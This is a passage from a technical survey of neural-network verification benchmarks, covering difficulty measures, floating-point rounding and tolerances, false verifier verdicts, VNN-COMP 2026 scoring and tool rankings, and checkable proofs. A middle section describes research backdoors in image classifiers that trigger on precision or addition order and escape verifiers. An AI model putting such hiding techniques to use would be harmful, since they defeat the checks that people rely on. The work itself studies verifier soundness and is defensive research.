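On oval21, instances 10 to 16 all have d above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on MNIST_fc, and at most two verifiers proved each one. Troxell and colleagues take the high values as a sign that the margin's sensitivity is spread over many inputs, but the difference between the benchmarks could come from image size alone. The value of d can't exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for the CIFAR-10 images in oval21. If the gradient's entries were independent draws from a normal distribution, d would be about 2/π times the number of inputs, or roughly 500 for MNIST and 1,960 for CIFAR-10.

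Two successful verifiers per instance is also close to the average for oval21. The five tools solved 20, 18, 15, 8 and 3 of its 30 instances, which averages to about 2.1 successful tools per instance. Comparing instances 10 to 16 with others on the same network would be a better test of whether verifiers fail more often when d is high.

### Interval instability and true instability

U counts neurons that appear unstable under interval bounds, which can include neurons that never switch. For x in [−1, 1], let

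p = ReLU(x + 2), q = ReLU(x + 1), r = ReLU(p − q).

The input to r is always (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1, so r is always active. Interval arithmetic gives p the range [1, 3] and q the range [0, 2], so it gives r an input range of [−1, 3]. U is therefore 1/3 for these three neurons, although none of them switches between active and inactive.

This problem doesn't arise in the first layer, because the interval for a single weighted sum over a box is exact. Li and Nguyen's experiments split neurons only in the first ReLU layer, so the pairs they added do switch. Intervals usually widen from one layer to the next, so U can rise with depth even if few neurons switch, and a high U may mainly reflect a network's depth.

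Finding the true fraction of unstable neurons would require the exact minimum and maximum of every neuron's weighted sum, and in deep layers computing each of these is as hard as solving a verification problem. Lower and upper limits on the fraction are much easier to compute. Any neuron that is active at one sample and inactive at another is truly unstable, so sampling gives a lower limit. Sound bounds on the weighted sums give an upper limit, and tighter bounds bring it closer to the lower one.

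### What sampling and selection can hide

The smallest sampled margin, M, can overestimate the true minimum but never underestimate it. On SoundnessBench instances with planted counterexamples, M would probably be positive even though the properties are false. These counterexamples lie within 2% of ε from the edge of the box in every coordinate. With ten inputs, a uniformly drawn point has a 1% chance per coordinate of landing close enough to the correct edge, and so a 10⁻²⁰ chance of doing so in all ten. Sampling near the boundary helps, but a box with 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners.

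An error in M carries over to G. If the true margin is 0.001 and the interval bound is −1, the relative gap should be 1,001. If the lowest margin found by sampling is 0.1, the computed gap is 11, and the instance looks much easier than it is. A PGD attack would usually give a better estimate because it searches for low margins.

Sampling also limits A. A thousand samples can yield at most a thousand different gradients, so A can't exceed ln 1000, or about 6.9, however many linear pieces the margin has.

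The choice of the five parts adds another uncertainty. Troxell and colleagues tried 22 other candidates, including parameter count, number of layers, gradient size and several combinations. They typically dropped a candidate because it correlated weakly with running time or timeouts, but they dropped some because they were hard to interpret or depended on the scale of the scores. Choosing measures by their correlation with the outcome tends to favour those that fit the tested instances by chance. Troxell and colleagues don't describe checking the final choice on a separate set of instances, so the AUCs may be lower on new benchmarks.

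### Changing one factor at a time

A measure can predict timeouts on new instances without causing them. For example, making a network deeper can widen its intervals, add unstable neurons and slow every bound calculation at the same time. To find out which of these causes the timeouts, an experiment has to change one factor while holding the others fixed.

ReluSplitter doesn't change the function a network computes. Splitting a neuron leaves the margin and its gradients unchanged, except for the gradient exactly at an offset, so M, A and d stay the same. IBP gives the same final bound on the original and split networks, so G stays the same too. Only U can change, and it doesn't always rise. In Li and Nguyen's three-neuron layer, splitting the stable neuron raises the number of unstable neurons from two to four but also adds stable neurons in the new layer, so U falls from 2/3 to 4/7. By the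 Difficulty Profile, the new instance looks slightly easier than the original. But many of Li and Nguyen's split instances took several times as long to verify as size-matched controls. The lost relation between opposed neurons slowed the verifiers, and no part of the profile measures it.

Other experiments can vary the margin while keeping the network's size fixed. Raising the constant Γ in a paired-bias instance increases the margin by the same amount everywhere and leaves the neurons' ranges and the gradients unchanged. With 32 pairs of the kind worked out earlier, a verifier using triangle relaxations needs no splits at Γ = 0.5 but must split 25 pairs at Γ = 0.1. Timing verifiers on such a series would measure the effect of the margin directly. The 46 published instances also differ in the number of pairs, the distance between biases, the image size and the depth, so they could isolate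 that effect only through comparisons between instances that match in these other respects.

GDVB, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, was an earlier attempt to vary difficulty systematically. It takes a trained seed network and changes architectural factors such as the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. It then uses distillation to train each new network to imitate the seed's outputs. This keeps the task roughly constant, but not the function each network computes. A deeper network may differ from the seed in its margins, its share of unstable neurons, and whether a property holds, so the extra layers are only one possible reason if a verifier times out on it.

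GDVB has still been useful as a source of hard problems. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), easy benchmarks encourage developers to add shortcuts, such as attacks and single-pass bounds, and reveal little about how a tool handles a large number of cases. The paper used GDVB to build 60 harder problems on CIFAR networks. Duong and colleagues later combined 38 generated MNIST networks with 16 properties and ran two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, on all 608 combinations for up to 200 seconds each. Their final benchmark has 90 problems. If they used those runs to choose the problems, the benchmark has the same bias as any other filtered by particular tools.

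### Predicting running time

Another approach is to predict what a particular verifier will do with an instance, rather than describe the instance alone. In their work on early termination, Kaulen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which runs would not finish within 600 seconds. Some inputs stay fixed during a run, such as the margin at the centre of the box, the lowest margin an attack found, the verifier's initial bounds and the number of unstable neurons. Others change as the search proceeds, including the number of open cases, the depth of the tree and the current bounds. Every ten seconds, the program checks the prediction and stops the run if the classifier's confidence in a timeout exceeds 99%.

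Across 11 benchmarks and up to three verifiers, the classifier caught an average of 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped an average of 5% of the solvable instances. These rates exclude instances that finished in the first ten seconds. Total running time fell by 64% on average, and few solved instances were lost.

This prediction is easy on some benchmarks. On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 193 of 500 instances in 51.73 GPU hours. If each of the 307 failures ran for the full ten minutes, they used 51.2 of those hours, and the successful runs averaged about ten seconds. Stopping every run after one minute would have saved about 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the classifier. But the one-minute limit might have lost up to 33 solved instances, while the classifier lost only one.

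The classifier is less reliable where one outcome is rare. On Conv Big, α,β-CROWN left only 11 of 929 instances unsolved, and the classifier identified 43% of the timeouts. For VeriNet on the Marabou benchmark, it misclassified 53% of the solvable instances that were still running after the first check.

Kaulen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each combination of benchmark and verifier, and many of the classifiers' inputs come from the verifier's own search, so the results don't provide a general scale of difficulty. König, who worked on the study, concludes that predicting exact running times for new instances seems impossible, although predicting timeouts is reliable.

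Kareem (2023), in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, tried to predict running time from features of the mixed-integer program that encodes an instance. The features were not enough to predict running time or to choose the fastest solver settings, but they did predict whether an instance was SAT or UNSAT with 98% accuracy. Accuracy can be high when one answer is much more common. For example, always guessing UNSAT would have been right for 94% of the MNIST instances on ReLU networks that König's GPU verifiers solved. Kareem also reports a 92% F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, so the features probably carry real information. But the test left out timeouts, the instances where predicting the answer would be most useful.

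## When the correct answer depends on arithmetic and tolerances

A small margin makes a proof hard to find. It can also leave the correct answer in doubt, because the network a verifier analyzes and the network that runs on a computer are slightly different functions. Verifiers normally treat weights, inputs and outputs as real numbers and arithmetic as exact. A computer stores each number in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits, and rounds after each operation. Single precision, the usual default in machine-learning libraries, keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and double precision keeps 53 (about 16 decimal digits).

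Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the difference with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Single precision has no number between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and the result is 0. In double precision, the sum is 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives 1 in either precision.

Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the format in which networks are exchanged, leaves out too many implementation details to determine the order of additions. Fast convolution methods rearrange the sums, and parallel processors group them in different ways. The grouping can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can change from run to run. One ONNX file therefore describes a single function over the real numbers but many floating-point functions.

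### How a margin of 0.00001 changes sign

Suppose a network's last step computes two class scores:

f_y = 300 + 0.00001 + 0.00001 + 0.00001

f_k = 300 + 0.00002

The exact margin, f_y − f_k, is 0.00001. Neighbouring single-precision numbers between 256 and 512 are 2⁻¹⁵ apart, or about 0.0000305. Adding 0.00001 to 300 therefore has no effect, and a program that evaluates the expression from left to right gets f_y = 300. But 0.00002 is more than half that spacing, so f_k rounds up.

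| Arithmetic | f_y | f_k | Margin | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 300.00003 | 300.00002 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Single precision, left to right | 300 | 300.0000305 | −0.0000305 | No |
| Single precision, small terms first | 300.0000305 | 300.0000305 | 0 | No |

Smaller scores can have the same problem, because a network adds many terms. When a neuron sums n products in single precision, the standard worst-case bound on the error is about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 784 products whose absolute values sum to 10, the bound is about 0.0005. Rounding errors partly cancel, so the actual error is usually much smaller, but it may still exceed a margin of 0.00001.

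Tolerances also affect verifiers that use an optimiser. Optimisers usually count a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a small threshold, such as 0.000001. If this lets one neuron's output be too low by that amount and later layers multiply the error by 20, the margin drops by 0.00002. A true margin of 0.00001 becomes −0.00001, and the optimiser reports a counterexample that doesn't exist. In a mixed-integer program, the optimiser may also accept s = 0.00001 as zero for a neuron's on-off variable. The constraint y ≤ us then lets an inactive neuron with u = 100 output 0.001.

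Hard instances often fall in this range because shrinking the margin is an easy way to make them harder. In VeriStress-GT, the MEAP instances have guaranteed margins as small as 0.00001. For the exact-radius instances, if the lowest margin falls linearly from 0.1 at the centre of the box to 0 at the exact radius, it is 0.0001 for a box at 0.999 of that radius and 0.00001 at 0.9999. Large weights have a similar effect. In the most extreme input-corner instances, a neuron's weighted sum can reach 200,000, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/64 apart.

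### False counterexamples on robust instances

All 225 VeriStress-GT instances are labeled UNSAT, so any SAT verdict contradicts the label. Troxell and colleagues recorded five such verdicts from Marabou, two from NeuralSAT, one from nnenum, and none from α,β-CROWN or PyRAT. Marabou's five are about 4% of the 127 instances on which it gave a definite answer. The shares for NeuralSAT and nnenum are about 1% each.

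Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these verdicts mainly to numerical tolerances. Several tools returned false SAT verdicts with the box set at just 0.999 of the exact radius. The researchers don't say how many of the eight came from such instances.

Running the network on a reported counterexample would normally show whether it is real, but here the result may depend on the arithmetic. Exact arithmetic would help. The stored weights and inputs are fractions, so a program can calculate a ReLU network's output without any rounding. There are three possible outcomes:

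- If the exact margin is zero or negative, the counterexample is real and the label is wrong.
- If the exact margin is positive but the single-precision margin is not, the verifier has found an input on which the running network fails.
- If both margins are positive, the verifier has accepted a point that violates nothing, probably because of a tolerance.

Troxell and colleagues count all eight verdicts as errors and don't report this check. A failure that occurs only in single precision still matters to someone about to deploy the network.

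### A bug that robust instances could not reveal

Troxell and colleagues also made exact-radius instances with boxes larger than that radius, so a counterexample had to exist. These instances exposed a false UNSAT verdict from a popular open-source verifier. The paper does not name the verifier, to preserve anonymity during peer review.

The cause was a logical error in a routine that ran a mixed-integer program before the main search. A robustness property fails if *any* competing class can match or overtake the correct one, so the verifier checks each competing class. The routine returned only the status of the last one it checked. If class 2 could overtake the correct class but class 3 could not, the routine would find a counterexample for class 2, go on to class 3, find none and report UNSAT.

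The corrected routine returns SAT as soon as one alternative has a counterexample. It returns UNSAT if it has ruled out every alternative, and "unknown" otherwise. The verifier's developers approved the fix.

On a robust instance, every alternative is impossible, so the last status is correct and the bug has no effect. Boxes slightly larger than the exact radius are good tests for the bug. The networks have five classes, so there are four alternatives, and usually only the nearest competitor can overtake. If that competitor is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the bug produces a false UNSAT three times out of four. An attack is also unlikely to find the counterexample first, because the counterexample lies in a tiny region at the edge of the box.

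### How reliable the constructed labels are

Troxell and colleagues describe all 225 labels as analytically proved, but the evidence is weaker for 53 of them.

The labels for the 22 polynomial networks have the weakest support. To check that the decision boundary does not enter the box, the constructor minimises the square of the margin, starting from 50 random points and taking at most 500 steps from each. It discards the instance if the smallest value it finds is below 10⁻⁶, which means a margin within 0.001 of zero. Otherwise it labels the instance robust, although a failed search, like a failed PGD attack, does not prove robustness.

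Verifiers have since provided better evidence for most of the polynomial labels. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the 22 instances, including all 11 that NeuralSAT proved. The search is still the only evidence for the other six labels. Four of those six instances have odd degrees, so the earlier comparison between odd and even degrees also assumes that those four properties are true.

The 31 exact-radius labels depend on an optimiser. In exact arithmetic the mixed-integer program gives the true radius, but Troxell and colleagues don't name the solver or its tolerances. Allowing constraints to be slightly violated usually makes the computed radius too small, which leaves the label correct. But optimisers also commonly stop once their best solution is within 0.01% of the proven limit, which can make the reported radius up to 0.01% too large. A box at 0.9999 of the reported radius could therefore touch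 a real counterexample. At 0.5 or 0.9 of the radius, an error of this size wouldn't matter.

The remaining 172 instances have short proofs that anyone can check by hand, but the proofs concern real numbers, and rounding the weights for storage can break them. In a MEAP pair, the constant terms are γ − w·x₀ and γ + w·x₀, and the proof relies on their sum being 2γ. With γ = 0.00001 and w·x₀ = 300, they should be −299.99999 and 300.00001. Single precision stores them as −300 and 300, whose sum is 0. Both neurons then output 0 at the centre of the box, so the margin is 0 and the property is false even if all later arithmetic is exact. The published instances may have values that avoid this, which could be checked by adding the stored constants exactly.

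The paired-bias proof is less fragile. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the neuron with the larger constant still has at least as large an output, provided the program computes their shared response the same way for both. The final layer could still introduce an error, because it averages many positive and negative terms in an order chosen by the software. The smallest guaranteed margin in this family, 0.001, is larger than that error unless the outputs are large.

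### The 2026 rule on counterexamples

The competition has to decide whether a reported counterexample is valid, and the decision affects both the tool that submitted it and any tool that reported UNSAT. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier competitions accepted points that missed a constraint by no more than a fixed tolerance. In 2025, the organisers published scores with and without a tolerance. Relaxing the constraints changes the problem. If a network's exact radius is 0.1 and the box has ε = 0.09999, the property is true. But a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs admits the counterexample at distance 0.1, which lies outside the box. One tool could then prove the original property while another submitted that counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

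In 2026, the submitted input had to lie inside the permitted set with no tolerance at all. The organisers ran the network on it with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, the reference program for ONNX files, and of its supporting software. They ignored any output values that the tool had reported. The result determined the class of the counterexample:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Result |
|---|---|---|
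| Inside the permitted set | Violates the property exactly | Full points, and UNSAT answers from other tools count as wrong |
| Inside the permitted set | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but UNSAT answers from other tools stand |

The more lenient class exists because a real counterexample near the boundary may evaluate slightly differently in the reference program than in the verifier. Under the new rule, such a counterexample can't invalidate a proof.

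Two tools can still give contradictory answers and both earn full points. If the smallest margin on the box is 0.00001, one tool can prove the property while another submits the point with that margin as a counterexample. The tolerance is also absolute. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change any classification, but it reduces a margin of 0.05 to 0.00005, which is within the tolerance.

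Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is a finite-precision calculation. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but a point very close to the boundary could change class under another version. The run also used the CPU of the machine type each team had chosen, so the hardware was not the same for every tool.

### Networks built to exploit rounding

Rounding errors can undermine a verifier's proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used these errors to find inputs that showed two verifiers were unsound. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors in the verifier's optimiser. These errors concealed a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular condition.

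Szász and colleagues built backdoors that respond to the environment in which the network runs, so even a verifier that is exact for the real-number network can miss them. In the simplest, a neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives different results in single and double precision, and the rest of the network uses that difference to switch between normal and malicious behaviour. They added this backdoor to a digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. One backdoored version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

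Three other backdoors respond to the order of addition. With Order1, the same network on the same GPU in PyTorch scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. Order3 adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ (or 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ in double precision), which gives 512. If the large number comes first or second, each later 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor. In a random ordering of the 513 weights, this would happen about 0.4% of the time.

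Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. They counted a verifier as sound against an attack only if it proved none of the images robust.

| Attack | Configurations that missed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 10 of 10 |
| Zombori and colleagues' network | 3 of 8 |

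A verifier that rounds carefully can still miss the result the running program produces. Interval arithmetic can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which guarantees that the interval contains the exact real-number result. For (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1, it gives the interval [1, 1], but a computer that adds the same numbers in another order can get 0. Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the running program may use any order. If the program always uses one known order, intervals computed in that order with the same rounding rules are sound.

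These results show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often ordinary networks fail. Order3 did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. In a network without tampering, changing the order usually changes the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly when the margin is very small, as it is in many of the hard instances described earlier.

### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

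One response is to verify the network's code, as software verifiers do with the C programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The code fixes the order of operations, so a proof covers rounding, but only for that implementation. A library that groups sums differently would need a new proof, even with the same weights.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for Lipschitz certificates like those of the deep contractive instances. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option because its rounding errors have known limits. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs. Szász and colleagues didn't test PyRAT, but their theorem implies that such a guarantee has to specify which orders of operations it covers.

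Benchmark designers can take the simpler precaution of requiring a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. An instance with a guaranteed margin of 0.01 and a worst-case error of 0.0005 has the same answer in both kinds of arithmetic. Its difficulty must then come from something other than a tiny margin, such as the dependence between neurons that makes the mirrored pairs hard.

### Proofs that another program can check

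Rounding and bugs would be less of a concern if verifiers supplied evidence for their UNSAT answers that a much smaller program could check. In their slides for *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced such proofs in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Each proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each branching point records a split into cases, and each final case has a list of multipliers that shows it is impossible.

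The two-neuron network by Swisa and Katz gives a small example. The property was that the output stays below 0.6, so a counterexample needs an output of at least 0.6. In the case where n₁ is active, the constraints are:

- −2x₁ + n₂ ≥ 0.6 (the output is too high)
- n₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 (the triangle's upper line)
- x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0

Combining the first two constraints gives 0.6 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.5. Adding 1.5 times x₁ ≥ 0 and 0.5 times x₂ ≥ 0 cancels the variables and leaves 0.6 ≤ 0.5, which is false. It may take an optimiser to find the multipliers 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, but they can be checked using only multiplication and addition. The upper line depends on the range of n₂'s weighted sum, so a complete proof also has to justify that range. When n₁ is inactive, n₂ is 0 and the first constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0.6, which is also false.

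If a rounding error leads the verifier to a false UNSAT answer, the check should fail at one of the final cases and warn the user. This works only if the checker's arithmetic is reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating point. Rounding could invalidate a contradiction that depends on a difference of 10⁻¹⁷, though not one as large as 0.6 ≤ 0.5. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes checking the multipliers as exact fractions, which takes time proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

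Proof size is a harder problem, because a proof that follows the search grows with the number of splits. With 20 mirrored pairs, it would need 1,048,576 final cases. Isac and colleagues explain that short proofs for every UNSAT instance would imply NP = coNP, which would settle a major open problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports proofs 37% to 82% smaller, which helps in practice but doesn't stop exponential growth.

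Proof production also has to cover the techniques that verifiers use. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to verifiers that replace the network with a simpler one. Outside neural networks, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) adds certificates to the general-purpose solver z3. If z3 can't yet justify a step, that step is marked as a hole, which always fails the check.

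Checked proofs would improve benchmarks as well as verifiers. A proof for one of the exact-radius instances would establish its label without relying on an optimiser's tolerances, and proofs could also provide ground truth for ordinary trained networks. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would still apply only to the real-number network unless they also bounded the rounding errors of the program that runs it.

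## What solve counts and rankings can show

A competition combines thousands of answers into one ranking. Even if every answer is correct, that ranking depends on how much each instance counts and on which instances the benchmarks contain.

### How the competition scores a tool

In VNN-COMP, a tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 points for each incorrect one. A timeout, an error or an "unknown" scores 0. Speed doesn't affect the score within the time limit. PyRAT proved one ACAS Xu property in 2 seconds and ACT proved it in 99 seconds, and both got 10 points.

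One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. If a tool is right with probability p, a guess pays on average only when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.9375.

The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark, divide by the highest total any tool reached, and multiply by 100. A negative total counts as 0. A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so the maximum in the 2026 regular track, which had 24 benchmarks, was 2,400.

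Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, however few instances the tools can solve. Suppose benchmark P is so hard that only one of its instances gets solved, while benchmark Q has 500 solvable instances:

| | Solved on P | Solved on Q | Total solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1 | 300 | 301 | 100 + 60 = 160 |
| Tool B | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

Tool A wins comfortably because its one answer on P is worth as much as all of tool B's answers on Q.

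The scaling is justified because without it, safeNLP's 1,080 instances could supply 32% of all points, while the 12 instances of cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems, could supply less than 0.4%. With scaling, one cersyve instance was worth 8.3 points in 2026 and one safeNLP instance was worth 0.09. Neither weighting reflects how much the problems matter outside the competition.

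Counting negative totals as 0 also weakens the penalty, because a tool that can't solve a benchmark risks nothing by guessing there. In 2026, no tool found a valid counterexample on four benchmarks: ViT, VGGNet16, the object detector YOLO, and NN4Sys, which covers networks used in databases and video streaming. A program that printed UNSAT for every instance would have scored 100 on each of these and about 73 on LinearizeNN, an aircraft taxiing benchmark where only one of the 60 properties is false. Its total would have been more than 470, ahead of SobolBox, a real entrant.

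### The 2026 ranking

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track. The last column combines incorrect answers with SAT answers that lacked a valid counterexample:

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved (of 3,373) | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
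| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, which came second. Both tools scored 100 on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The traffic signs benchmark accounts for 38.9 points of the lead, because α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22. Those 14 extra counterexamples earned as many points as 420 safeNLP instances would. α,β-CROWN would still have come first without the traffic signs benchmark, by 26.5 points.

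On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN had more correct answers than Vibecheck, 59 to 53, but a single penalty reduced its points from 590 to 440. Vibecheck therefore scored the full 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 83.0. Without the penalty, Vibecheck would have scored 89.8 and α,β-CROWN 100, and the overall gap between them would have been 27 points wider.

A tool's score also depends on which other tools enter. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 on ViT with 123 proofs because ACT reported 200. If ACT had not entered, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 with the same proofs.

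Third place depended on the safeNLP benchmark. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers there, but 86 penalties made its benchmark total negative, so it received zero points for safeNLP. If those 86 instances had counted as unsolved, it would have earned 89.2 points and finished at 1,814.7, about one point ahead of PyRAT. As on SoundnessBench, some or all of the penalties may be for invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

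Tools that can read many kinds of network also have an advantage in the ranking. Bright, from the University of Kent, handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and it scored on 11 benchmarks. On those 11, Bright earned 1,000.5 points and PyRAT earned 995.4. PyRAT finished four places higher because it also scored on the other 13. A user with an ordinary ReLU network would learn more from the scores on the 11 shared benchmarks than from the final ranking.

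Entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track, and those with too few votes go into an extended track with its own ranking. Entrants have little reason to vote for networks their tools can't read, so the regular track probably favours types of network that are already widely supported. Only six tools appear in the 2026 ranking of the extended track, which had six benchmarks and 245 instances. The top three were the same as in the regular track, with 600.0 points for α,β-CROWN, 574.0 for Vibecheck and 478.0 for PyRAT.

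Two benchmarks in the extended track also show why totals need a closer look. On monotonic ACAS Xu, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances, so the benchmark does not test whether tools can prove properties. On the adaptive cruise control benchmark, which also has 50 instances, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. So tools must have received full points for contradictory answers on at least one instance, which the rule on near-miss counterexamples allows.

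### How the mix of instances decides the total

On the 225 robust instances of VeriStress-GT, Troxell and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN proved 193 and Marabou 122. These totals depend heavily on which constructors supplied the instances. The table recalculates them for two subsets. One leaves out the 50 deep contractive instances, which every tool solved. The other keeps only the six constructors whose networks all four of these tools could read:

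| Tool | All 225 | Without the 50 contractive instances (175) | Six shared constructors (168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 (86%) | 143 (82%) | 142 (85%) |
| NeuralSAT | 188 (84%) | 138 (79%) | 142 (85%) |
| PyRAT | 160 (71%) | 110 (63%) | 143 (85%) |
| Marabou | 122 (54%) | 72 (41%) | 122 (73%) |

The fifth tool, nnenum, proved 102 instances but couldn't read the networks from six of the nine constructors.

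α,β-CROWN solves 33 more instances than PyRAT over all 225, but one fewer on the shared constructors. Its lead comes from 18 attention instances that PyRAT doesn't support and 16 polynomial instances that PyRAT failed to prove. Marabou's solve rate rises from 54% to 73% on the shared constructors because they leave out 57 attention and polynomial instances, which it can't process. The higher figure is better for comparing search methods on ReLU networks, but the lower one is more relevant to someone who needs to verify attention networks, because an unsupported network gives them no result, just like a timeout.

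It can be hard to tell whether a verifier timed out or didn't support the network. Troxell and colleagues list PyRAT's 22 failures on polynomial networks as timeouts in one table, but apparently count them as errors or unsupported instances in the totals.

The contractive instances raise every tool's solve rate and shrink the differences between tools. VeriStress-GT is a generator, so anyone could add more of them. If another 450 were added and both α,β-CROWN and Marabou solved them all, α,β-CROWN's rate would rise to 95% and Marabou's to 85% without any change to either program.

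Two older competition benchmarks that Troxell and colleagues ran on the same machine give conflicting rankings:

| Tool | MNIST_fc (of 90) | oval21 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 47 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | 41 | 15 |
| Marabou | 38 | 20 |
| nnenum | 37 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 35 | 18 |

PyRAT ranks first on MNIST_fc, which has fully connected networks, and fourth on oval21, which has convolutional ones. NeuralSAT ranks last on MNIST_fc and second on oval21. Adding the two columns hides most of these differences, because the totals for PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT are all between 53 and 58.

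Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Marabou leads NeuralSAT by only two instances on oval21. If the two tools were equally good and disagreed on only two instances, there would be a 50% chance that the same tool solved both. If they disagreed on more, a lead of two would mean even less. Marabou's lead of 17 over nnenum is large enough to interpret.

### Hardware, time limits and averages

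α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT may have solved fewer instances because Troxell and colleagues ran them on a CPU-only server, since both ran on GPUs in the competition. But running every tool on a GPU would be no fairer to programs that can't use one. In the 2026 competition, teams chose among machines of similar price, and ten of the 13 tools ran on one with a GPU.

König tried to match costs more directly. A cloud machine with a GPU cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a small CPU machine, so the study cut the GPU tools' time limit by that factor, from an hour to about 77 seconds. With the shorter limit, α,β-CROWN solved 2,245 MNIST instances with ReLU networks, down from 2,247. BaDNB, a GPU verifier from the Oval project, solved 2,217 CIFAR-10 instances, down from 2,332. The best CPU tool on the MNIST instances, VeriNet, solved 1,799 with the full hour. The prices are for hardware similar but not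 identical to König's, and König calls the comparison illustrative. Still, cutting the time limit by 98% reduced the number of instances each of these GPU tools solved by less than 5%.

When many runs time out, a ranking by average running time can depend on the time limit the experimenters chose. On MNIST_fc, Marabou averaged 211.5 seconds per instance and α,β-CROWN 224.8, counting each timeout as 360 seconds, although α,β-CROWN solved three more instances. If every failure ran to the limit, Marabou's successful runs averaged about 8 seconds and α,β-CROWN's about 63, and nearly all of Marabou's overall average came from instances it never solved. Under the same assumption, a 900-second limit with no further successes would reverse the order, with averages of about 524 seconds for Marabou and 519 for α,β-CROWN.

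A single timeout can also dominate an average over few instances. In the polynomial experiments, α,β-CROWN proved four of the five degree-18 instances in 8.5 seconds on average and timed out on the fifth. The published mean for all five is 68.4 seconds, well above the time of any successful run and well below that of the timeout. The median would be closer to a typical run but would not reflect the timeout.

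A cactus plot avoids some of these problems. It orders a tool's solved instances by running time, so a reader can see how many the tool solved within any time limit. The competition report includes one for each benchmark. If two tools' curves cross, the better tool depends on how long the user is willing to wait.

### Verifiers that solve different instances

Two tools with the same solve count may have solved the same instances or entirely different ones. König measures this by imagining that a user runs several verifiers in parallel and accepts whichever answer comes back. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number that would be lost without it:

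MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

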